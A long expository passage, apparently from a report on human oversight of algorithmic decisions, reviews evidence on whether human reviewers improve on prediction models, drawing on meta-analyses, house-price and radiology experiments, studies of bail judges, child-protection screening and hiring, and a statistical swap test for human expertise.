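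In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) turned to newer systems, using AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI. By late October, the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone.

| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Experiments with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
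| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people in both sets of experiments. But on average, the person or the AI alone, whichever was better at the task, got better measured results than the two together.

In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (effect size +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

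A lender's model probably predicts repayment better than a reviewer who reads the same bank records, so these averages suggest that the reviewer would make decisions worse. But they are a poor guide to a reviewer who has also made a telephone call. The 2024 analysis tested many possible influences on the results, including the type of task and whether the AI gave explanations, but not whether people had information the AI lacked. Some experiments rule out such information by design, as Rastogi and colleagues complained.

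The comparison with the better party is also demanding because researchers identify the better party after seeing the results. If a person and a model are about equally good, luck partly determines which performs better in a given experiment, and an organisation has to choose between them before it knows the result.

Dividing the work looks more promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive (+0.22) but not distinguishable from zero. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. That is mildly encouraging for feature allocation, but dividing subtasks is different from dividing facts, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The *AutoAnalysis* researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of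 the AI agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the latest models.

### Photographs the model did not have

Hemmer and colleagues tested what happens when people have information the model lacks. They recruited 120 people online to estimate the prices of 15 houses, and analysed the answers of 101 after removing extreme ones. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its only inputs were each house's street, city, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these details, and a randomly chosen group, 48 of the 101, also saw a photograph of the outside of the house. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the model's, and then gave a final one.

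| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With photographs, people using the model had errors about 9% smaller than the model's own, a statistically significant difference. Without photographs, the improvement was 2%, which could easily be chance. In both groups the model was more accurate than people working alone, so, based on the meta-analysis, one would expect people to make the model's estimates worse. The improvement with photographs is the clearest experimental support for giving reviewers information the model does not use.

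Choosing the closer of the two estimates for every house, the participant's or the model's, would have reduced the model's average error by $61,970 in the group with photographs. Participants reduced it by $15,071, about a quarter as much. They gained $27,860 on the houses where their own estimates were closer, but lost a net $12,789 on the others, mainly by changing model estimates that they should have left alone. Nobody can choose perfectly without knowing the prices, so a realistic target would be lower. Even so, participants trusted the model too much on some houses and interfered too much on others.

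The experiment has several limits. The participants weren't professional valuers, the prices were asking prices, and everyone valued the same 15 houses. Everyone in the second group had a photograph of every house, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can recognise a worthless extra fact. It is also older than its 2025 publication date suggests, since the team described this line of research in May 2022 in Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues' *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*. A developer today could give the photographs to a model that reads images, which might remove much of the human advantage in this task. A hospital stay that nobody has recorded is a more durable example of information the model lacks, because a developer can't add it to the model's inputs.

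### The same weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a pattern they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm's about the same weight each time, whether or not they have important information that the algorithm lacks. People who do this would be expected to change the algorithm's estimate too little in some cases and too much in others.

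Suppose a reviewer always weights the model's estimate of default risk at 60% and her own at 40%. As before, the lender profits only from loans with a default risk below 20%.

| | House painter | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What the call reveals | A hospital stay, now over | Nothing relevant to repayment |
| Model's estimate | 30% | 24% |
| Reviewer's own estimate | 10% | 12% |
| Reviewer's weighted average | 22% | 19.2% |
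| Best available estimate | 10% | 24% |

The hospital stay should lower the painter's estimated risk by 20 percentage points. The reviewer lowers it by only 8 and turns away a good customer. She learned nothing useful about the second applicant, so she should keep the model's estimate. But she read his bank records too generously, and averaging her estimate with the model's lowers his estimated risk by almost 5 points. She approves a loan that loses 0.2 units on average.

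The reviewer could not get both decisions right by giving her own estimate a fixed weight. She would have to give it more than half the weight to approve the painter, but less than a third to refuse the second applicant.

The general case needs only a little algebra. Let f be the model's estimate from the records, h the reviewer's own estimate from the same records, and g the change that her private fact justifies. If the model has read the records well, the best estimate is f + g. A reviewer who gives her own estimate a weight of w arrives instead at

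f + w(h − f) + wg

She therefore makes only a fraction w of the change that her private fact justifies, and adds the same fraction of her disagreement with the model about the records. For the painter, h equals f, so the whole error comes from making too small a change. For the second applicant, g is zero, so the whole error comes from her misreading.

A fixed weight makes sense when both parties have equally good evidence about every case, but it fails when one person's information is decisive in some cases and useless in others, as it is for a reviewer who phones applicants.

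Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for the habit in an online experiment. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to follow the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Predicting product demand is very different from deciding on a loan, and a loan officer who sees hundreds of cases might learn to vary the weight she gives the algorithm. But to learn this she would need to find out how her decisions turned out, which she can't do for the applicants she refused.

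### Radiologists with a patient's history

Professionals might handle their own information better than people recruited online. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz tested this with radiologists, who judged X-rays with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The history is the reviewer-only information because the AI used only the image.

The radiologists' judgements improved when they had the history, but the AI's predictions did not improve them uniformly. According to the working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also double-counted evidence by failing to allow for the overlap between what the AI had detected and what they already knew.

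Correcting only one of these mistakes could backfire. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more without explaining that it uses some of the same information they do, they might count the same shadow on an X-ray twice with greater confidence.

The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case is best given either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This is a serious objection to the usual form of human review, but not to giving people more information, since the history helped. The lender could apply this conclusion by sending the applicants for whom a call could matter to a reviewer who never sees the score, and letting the model decide the rest. It would then have to treat the model's significant decisions as solely automated, with the safeguards the law requires. It would also need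 a way to tell in advance which applicants have something important to explain.

The 2023 study describes the image-reading AI of that time. A newer system might read the written history along with the X-ray, so the radiologist would have to ask the patient something new to get information the system lacks.

### Telling people which features the model uses

The lift company in the earlier hiring example gave its manager a note listing what the score covered and what it left out. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling participants which features the algorithm used. Prediction error fell by 25%, and the method worked even when participants couldn't see how the algorithm combined the features.

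The algebra suggests why such a short list could help. A reviewer who knows that the score already reflects the bank records has less reason to add her own reading of them to the estimate. She also knows that the model does not account for the hospital stay, so she can apply the full change herself.

Their third experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all by encouraging them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. In the algebra, this means estimating g and leaving f alone. Error fell by 34%. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so they are weak evidence that this approach is better than a list of features, but it follows more directly from the diagnosis. The reviewer of the second applicant would look for information she has that the model doesn't use, find none, and keep the 24%.

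The reviewer does not learn from either method how large g should be. She may know that the model does not use hospital stays but not know whether a stay should lower the risk by 2 points or by 20. If the lender has enough past cases, it can give her figures from them, and it could also add hospital stays to the model, subject to the legal restrictions on health data.

### Asking for an adjustment

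The lender could also change the question it asks the reviewer. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared two ways of adding a person's information to an algorithm's prediction. One asks the person for a complete forecast. The other asks only for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its prediction to account for information it doesn't use.

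They proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions if people are inconsistent. Someone making a complete forecast has to process the algorithm's data as well as their own, which introduces random errors each time. Asking only for the adjustment avoids those errors. If a person were perfectly consistent, the software could learn how they use the shared data and allow for it, so asking for a complete forecast would work equally well. The advantage of asking for an adjustment also shrinks as people become more erratic in using their private information, because those errors affect the adjustment too. Experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported these predictions.

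Software can also decide how much weight to give the person's answer and the AI's. In *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, Liu and Steyvers study a counting task in which people and the AI have different types of information. They propose a statistical method that combines the two predictions according to the quality of the information behind each. This avoids a fixed weight, but somebody must first judge that quality. That is feasible for a counting task, where researchers know the right answer, but much harder for a rare fact that may never have come up.

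Either method may create a legal problem. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer who types "reduce by 20 points" and lets the software determine the outcome might count as only entering data. The lender could avoid this by showing her the adjusted estimate and letting her decide, but she might then start averaging again.

### Prompts to think about missing facts

Holstein and colleagues tested a lighter intervention in 2022. Participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses from a table of facts about each house and a model's predicted price. The researchers withheld some of the facts from the model, choosing ones that were especially good predictors of price on their own so that participants would have a chance to improve on the model's prediction. Some participants saw prompts to reflect on these missing facts. Everyone learned the actual price after each of the first 12 predictions,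 and the researchers used the remaining 12 houses as the test.

The prompts changed how participants combined the model's prediction with the facts it lacked, but did not reliably make the participants' own predictions more accurate. The effects also depended on how much participants already knew about house prices.

The house-price study is the closest thing to an independent test of feature transparency, and its result is less encouraging than the 25% reduction that Balakrishnan and colleagues found. The two interventions differ, since a list of the model's features tells people what not to adjust for as well as what to add. Participants in the house-price study had also seen 12 actual prices before the test, so they may already have noticed when the model was wrong and had less to gain from a prompt. Either difference could explain the weaker result. The benefit of disclosure may also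 depend on the task, so a lender should test its own note before relying on it.

A prompt can do harm if it makes a weak fact seem important. Showing the question "Have you considered the applicant's health?" for every applicant encourages the reviewer to make some allowance for health every time, which would turn a useful reminder into another fixed adjustment. An open question, such as "What do you know that the score doesn't cover?", at least lets the reviewer answer "nothing".

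### Explanations of what the model adds

The 2024 meta-analysis found that, on average, explaining an AI's output did not significantly change how well people performed with it. *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation, but it does not claim that explanations caused the improvement.

What an explanation covers may matter more than whether one is given. The house-price experiment described earlier (Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three screens. The first gave no explanation, and the second used SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the model's prediction. The third added a version of SHAP that highlights the features through which the model offers information the person's own judgement lacks, and errors fell most with this screen.

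In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses without help, using six facts such as the living area and year of construction, and then revised all 12 estimates with the AI's assistance. The first estimates therefore record what people thought before the model's predictions could influence them. Most offices would find this procedure hard to copy because reviewers would have to work through each batch of cases twice.

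In this experiment, the model had the extra information. The result still supports telling people where their information differs from the model's, because an ordinary explanation draws much of their attention to features they have already taken into account.

### Which remedies have held up

| Remedy | Result | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people which features the algorithm uses | 25% lower error | Prompts about missing facts, a related method, had weaker results |
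| Have people use only private information to depart from the algorithm | 34% lower error | Ibrahim and colleagues found support for a similar method |
| Prompt people to think about missing facts | Changed predictions without reliably improving them | No direct replication |
| Highlight what the model adds to the person's judgement | Lower error than with ordinary explanations | A later paper reuses the same data |

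No independent team appears to have directly replicated any of these remedies. The best supported is to ask people only for the change that their private information justifies, because a mathematical argument and experiments with different groups of people both support it. But Jordan Tong worked on both of the studies behind it, so researchers with no connection to the idea still need to test it. The *OmniMechanism* paper reanalyzes Guo and colleagues' experiment, with no new participants.

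The general pattern in the meta-analyses has held up better. The 2026 analysis covers almost entirely different studies and a different kind of AI, yet it also found that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The same researchers produced both analyses, using experiments by hundreds of others.

Language models make the most promising remedies harder to apply. A lender can give its reviewer a complete list of the features in a conventional credit model, and a fact that isn't on the list hasn't affected the score. If a language model reads the painter's whole application, the list might contain only "application form, covering letter, bank records". A reviewer who sees the hospital stay mentioned in the letter can't tell from this list how much weight, if any, the model gave it. If the model has already made the full 20-point change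 and she makes it too, she counts the stay twice.

The lender could run the model again with that sentence removed and show the reviewer how much the score changes. If it barely changes, she has good reason to treat the stay as information the model didn't use, even though it was in the text. This would give her a separate answer for each case, which a fixed list of features can't do, but she would have to know which sentence to test. The experiments described here don't show whether reviewers would use such a tool well.

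## Evidence from courts, child protection and hiring

In the house-price experiments, the researchers knew the price of every house. In real decisions about people, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Researchers studying bail judges, child-protection workers and hiring managers have found ways around this problem, but their results differ on whether professionals use their extra information well.

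### Outcomes that a decision hides

In the selective-labels problem, past decisions determine which cases have known outcomes (called "labels" in machine learning). A court learns whether a defendant will misbehave before trial only if a judge releases him, and an employer learns how long an applicant will stay only if a manager hires her.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 800, but only 700 of them are people the judge released. Of those 700, 95 miss court or are arrested again. The judge kept the other 100 in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's rate would be 11.9% if none of them missed court or were rearrested, and 24.4% if all of them did. The court's records therefore can't show whether the judge or the algorithm did better.

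Filling the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who have similar files assumes that the judge's extra information is worthless, which is the point in question. If she jailed those 100 people because of something real that the files omit, they are more dangerous than the released defendants, and this method makes the algorithm look better than it is. A lender would make the same mistake if it estimated the house painter's chance of repaying from other applicants with similar bank records, when its reviewer had refused her because of something she said on the telephone.

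### Bail judges in New York

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that used a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. The judges could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers. They never saw the algorithm's score, so the study covers their unaided judgement and not overrides of the algorithm.

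To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore get similar defendants, but lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would have jailed. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They counted those the algorithm ranked riskiest as jailed until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, then compared the remaining crime with the crime under that judge.

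In one simulation, using the algorithm instead of the judges' decisions cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities.

The researchers also trained a model to predict, from the file alone, whom the judges would release. Following those predictions would have led to less crime than the judges' decisions did. Since the model leaves out whatever a judge noticed in the courtroom, that information seems to have added noise. But the model also leaves out the effects of tiredness, mood and inconsistency, and the comparison can't separate these from the effect of misleading impressions of defendants.

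### Judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who had an algorithm's advice. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and whether the defendant was on probation or parole. It then recommended release or detention.

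The judge received this recommendation in a written report, which also included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's race, sex, address and telephone number, and a detailed description of the charges. Sometimes it also included a warning from a court officer, for example that the defendant had threatened a witness. Judges generally decided from the report before the video hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and in which they seldom asked the defendant anything. Most of their extra information therefore came from the report, and much of it could have gone into the algorithm.

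The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of people. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so they had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They did this by extending the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12% and judges who release 90% see 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would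 see 14%.

Because cases were randomly assigned, the researchers could estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Otherwise, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, which would have put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. On average, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The result held when the researchers extrapolated less far, counted only violent crime, or analyzed defendants separately by race and age. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same finding.

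An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. Another of the study's results is consistent with this estimate. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. These figures suggest that the people in jail were safer than those released, since only about 9% of them would have got into trouble if released. But an error of one point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points.

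### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise, so this was not just luck.

Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could not reliably identify the judges in that 10%, so they compared two looser groups. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would have qualified. The better group still reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the other group increased it by 3.5 points.

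The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm also used. Angelova and colleagues used those shared facts to build models that imitated each group, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

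The reports offer some clues about how the weaker and better judges differed. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were much less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these are weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing to release people with a warning from the court officer or a charge of violence against an adult, even though both predict misconduct. They also set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often, although the report did not show what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often set conditions such as drug treatment, supervision, or staying away from a victim.

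The researchers also measured judges' release rates after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, but the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

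In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race, when setting financial conditions. Work in law enforcement was the only part of a judge's career that predicted skill, and judges who had done it were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Years of experience and a law degree made no detectable difference.

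These clues explain only a small part of the gap. Adding the extra facts from the reports to the researchers' imitation of the weaker judges increased the share it accounted for from 0.7 to 1.0 of the 3.5 points. Almost none of the better judges' advantage came from consistently using anything in the reports. They evidently knew or noticed something useful, but the study could not identify what it was, so a court would struggle to teach it to the other 90%.

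### Screeners shown the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores calls to the child-abuse hotline from 1 to 20, using administrative records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later take a child into care. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, the screener has the highest score of any child in the report, the family's historical records and whatever the caller said. If that score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

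For a time, a software fault caused the county to display some wrong scores. The system had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child services, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the research. De-Arteaga and her co-authors later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

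This design avoids the selective-labels problem because it compares the screeners' decisions with a corrected score and doesn't require data on what happened to children whom nobody visited. But the corrected score is only an estimate, so the study can't show that the screeners were right about any particular child.

The study is good evidence for giving reviewers access to the original records, because the screeners could look up the correct version of facts that the model was supposed to have. It is weaker evidence that the screeners used the caller's account well, because they had both sources and nobody separated the effects of the two.

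Two later studies looked at the same county. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of screening. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports leading to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county knows whether it investigated each report, so selective labels don't affect this comparison. But a smaller gap doesn't show whether workers investigated the right reports, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear.

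Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed child welfare workers and observed them on the job. The workers described using context that the model doesn't capture, such as details of what the caller alleges. They also described pressure from the agency over how closely they followed the score. Their accounts are a useful starting point for deciding what a reviewer should look at, but they can't show that the workers judged this context accurately. In the experiment on predicting students' grades, for example, interviewers found random answers as useful as real ones.

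### A randomised trial of a child-protection score

The strongest evidence in favour of professionals comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, updated February 2026), a randomised trial in a Colorado county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look at a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child going into foster care within two years. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

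The model used only past child-welfare records, all of which the workers could look up. The workers also knew about the new allegation and the family's contact with the criminal justice system, and they remembered details from earlier investigations.

Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams discussed their cases with access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply follow the score, since they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. The gap in harm between disadvantaged children and others roughly halved, but this could be chance, and only 4% of the children in the sample were Black.

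Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. An agency's own files would contain little about the children it decided not to visit, so using hospital records solves the selective-labels problem for the main result. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

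This result is surprising because the theory of double counting predicts that a score will mislead people who already have all the evidence behind it. But the theory assumes that they have absorbed the evidence. These teams had only minutes for each family, so they may not have carefully read the long case histories available to them. Their notes suggest that the score led them to focus their discussions more on information the model didn't use, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since the last report. The benefits were greatest in the more complicated cases.

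The trial shows that adding a score helped teams who had more information than the model. It didn't directly test whether those teams made better decisions than the model would have made alone, because letting the algorithm decide for some families was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than the teams with the score. This estimate is less certain than the trial's results, because when a team visits a child who then stays out of hospital, nobody can know whether the visit prevented an injury or was unnecessary. The study also covers a single county and belongs to a research programme that the score's developer helps to lead. A similar trial elsewhere was too small to detect effects on children's health, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

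### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red based on their answers. Managers also had the application and an interview, and could hire a yellow applicant even when a green one was available.

The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare recruits hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs where people leave so soon that much of their time with the firm is paid training.

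Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants but overrode the test at different rates. The managers who overrode it more often hired people who left sooner. If they had done so because they learned something useful at the interview, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as other managers' recruits.

This approach compares whole groups of recruits, so it needs outcomes only for the people each manager hired. The researchers also found that green applicants whom a manager passed over and the firm hired later tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. Neither comparison is as reliable as random assignment. A manager at an unpleasant workplace might make more exceptions because good applicants turn down the job, and recruits there would leave sooner regardless of who chose them. Managers may also have had goals other than long service,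 such as hiring someone who sells more in six months than others do in a year.

The more recent recruitment trial in the Philippines had no group in which a model chose alone, so it can't show whether the recruiters' judgement improved on the test scores.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study compared people with.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
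|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Algorithm alone, simulated | Judges did worse |
| Angelova and colleagues | Algorithm alone, at the judge's own release rate | 90% of judges did worse |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Managers who followed the test more closely | Managers who overrode it more often did worse |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Displayed scores that were right or wrong | Screeners followed wrong scores less often |
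| Cheng and colleagues | Algorithm alone | Workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap |
| Grimon and Mills | The same kind of team without a score | Teams with the score did better |

The bail studies tested whether people improve on an algorithm, while the Colorado trial tested whether people make better decisions with one. Both findings fit the pattern in the meta-analyses, in which people with AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. The bail results do conflict with Grimon and Mills's *estimate* that their teams would beat the score alone.

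If that estimate is right, the quality of the extra information is probably the main reason. A hotline call describes something that has just happened to a child, and the Colorado score used no information from it. The bail algorithm already had the current charges and the criminal record, which left the judges with details such as an address and a telephone number. The models also differed in how closely they predicted what the decision-makers needed to know, and people have more room to improve on a model that predicts something else. The law requires bail judges in that city to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicts. A child-protection score predicts removal into care, but the team has to decide whether a visit would help, and a family with a bad history may have nothing new for an investigator to find.

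This advantage may not last. Every model in these six studies used coded data or test answers, but a language model could also read the screener's notes on the call. The county would then have to find out whether its workers still knew anything that was not in the notes.

Feedback on past decisions may also matter, though none of the studies varied it. When a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge, so a bail judge rarely sees the results of her overrides and never sees how the people she jailed would have behaved. A hiring manager finds out when a recruit leaves, but not how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. In the Colorado trial, 70% of the reports concerned families with earlier records, so the team often had some evidence of what had followed a previous decision. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics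 of people who misbehaved after release. This feedback would still leave out everyone in jail, and a judge who heard only about failures might become too strict.

Incentives affect how closely people follow a recommendation, whatever they know about the case. The economist Albright studied bail in Kentucky using a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. She attributes this to judges getting less of the blame if something goes wrong after they follow the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed. The judges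 presumably knew as much about their defendants just before the election as just after it, so the difference was how much they stood to lose by being seen to release the wrong person.

Finally, organisations differ in whether they employ someone to use the extra information. The Colorado teams met to combine the allegation with the family's history, and one member looked up records while another took notes. The bail judges had usually decided before the defendant appeared on the screen. But employing someone to use the information is not enough. Hiring managers are employed to interview people and act on what they learn, and those who did so most had the worst results. The Colorado teams also discussed each case with colleagues, which a manager choosing alone doesn't have to do, and the score improved equity more when the teams were larger. The trial did not assign workers to teams at random,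 so the result for larger teams could reflect which workers or cases were there on a particular morning.

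## Testing whether review adds independent judgement

The studies of bail and child protection used thousands of cases, and often relied on how courts happened to assign them. A single lender that wants to know whether its reviewer adds anything usually starts with how often she overrides the model, a figure it already has.

### Why override rates are ambiguous

A reviewer who corrects every mistake and one who overrides at random can have the same rate of agreement with the model. Suppose two lenders each decide 1,000 applications, and the reviewer at each overrides 20 of the model's recommendations, so both lenders report 98% agreement. At the first lender, the model makes 20 mistakes and the reviewer corrects all of them. At the second, the model makes 200 mistakes and the reviewer chooses her 20 overrides at random. On average, she corrects 4 mistakes and adds 16, which leaves 212 wrong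 decisions.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. The bail judges who overrode 18% of recommendations were not rubber-stamping them, but most of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

Comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the model's doesn't settle the question either. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give the example of an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, plus some luck. The algorithm has only the first quantity and uses it precisely. The expert can tell only whether each quantity is above or below average. The expert may well make larger errors than the algorithm, yet still has information about the second quantity that the algorithm lacks.

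### Swapping judgements between matching cases

Alur and colleagues therefore test whether a person can tell apart cases that look identical to the model. The two house painters with the same bank records are such a pair. If the reviewer predicts that the first will repay and the second will default, and she is right, then either she knew something the records don't show or she was lucky. The test estimates how likely luck is:

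1. Collect past cases with the model's inputs, the reviewer's judgement and the outcome.
2. Pair each case with another that has the same inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
3. Count the reviewer's errors.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement the reviewer made about the other. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, say 1,000.
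6. Find the share of these swapped versions that have fewer errors than the real judgements, counting ties as half.

If the reviewer used only the model's inputs, swapping her judgements about two matching cases should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. A very small share in step 6 is evidence that she used other information.

For example, a lender makes small trial loans to 20 applicants so that it will learn every outcome. The applicants form ten pairs, and the two applicants in each pair have identical records. The reviewer predicts each outcome in advance.

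| Number of pairs | Reviewer's predictions and the outcomes | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The two predictions are the same, or the two outcomes are | None |
| 5 | She predicted that one would default, and that one did | Two more errors |
| 1 | She predicted that one would default, and the other did | Two fewer errors |

Only the last six pairs matter, and their coins can fall in 64 ways. One of the 64 produces fewer errors than the reviewer made, and six produce the same number. Counting ties as half gives 4 in 64, or about 6%, so luck is still a plausible explanation. Twice as many pairs in the same proportions would lower the figure to about 1%.

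The test works even if the reviewer saw the model's score. Both painters have the same score, so copying it can't help her distinguish them. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation makes the same decision for both members of each matching pair, which leaves no differences in her decisions to test.

### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the need for admission from nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

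The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home at first and readmitted within 30 days.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
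| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was more accurate than the doctors and missed almost no additional serious cases. A hospital that looked only at this table might reasonably automate the decision.

In the swap test, which used 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. The reported probability that the real decisions would do this much better by chance was below 0.1%. The doctors could evidently distinguish some patients whom no algorithm using only those nine facts could tell apart.

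The result shows that the doctors had extra information, but not that they had much of it. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs a swap made no difference, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. The test also required only that the doctors use information beyond the nine facts. A model with access to the patient's medication list might account for the blood thinners too.

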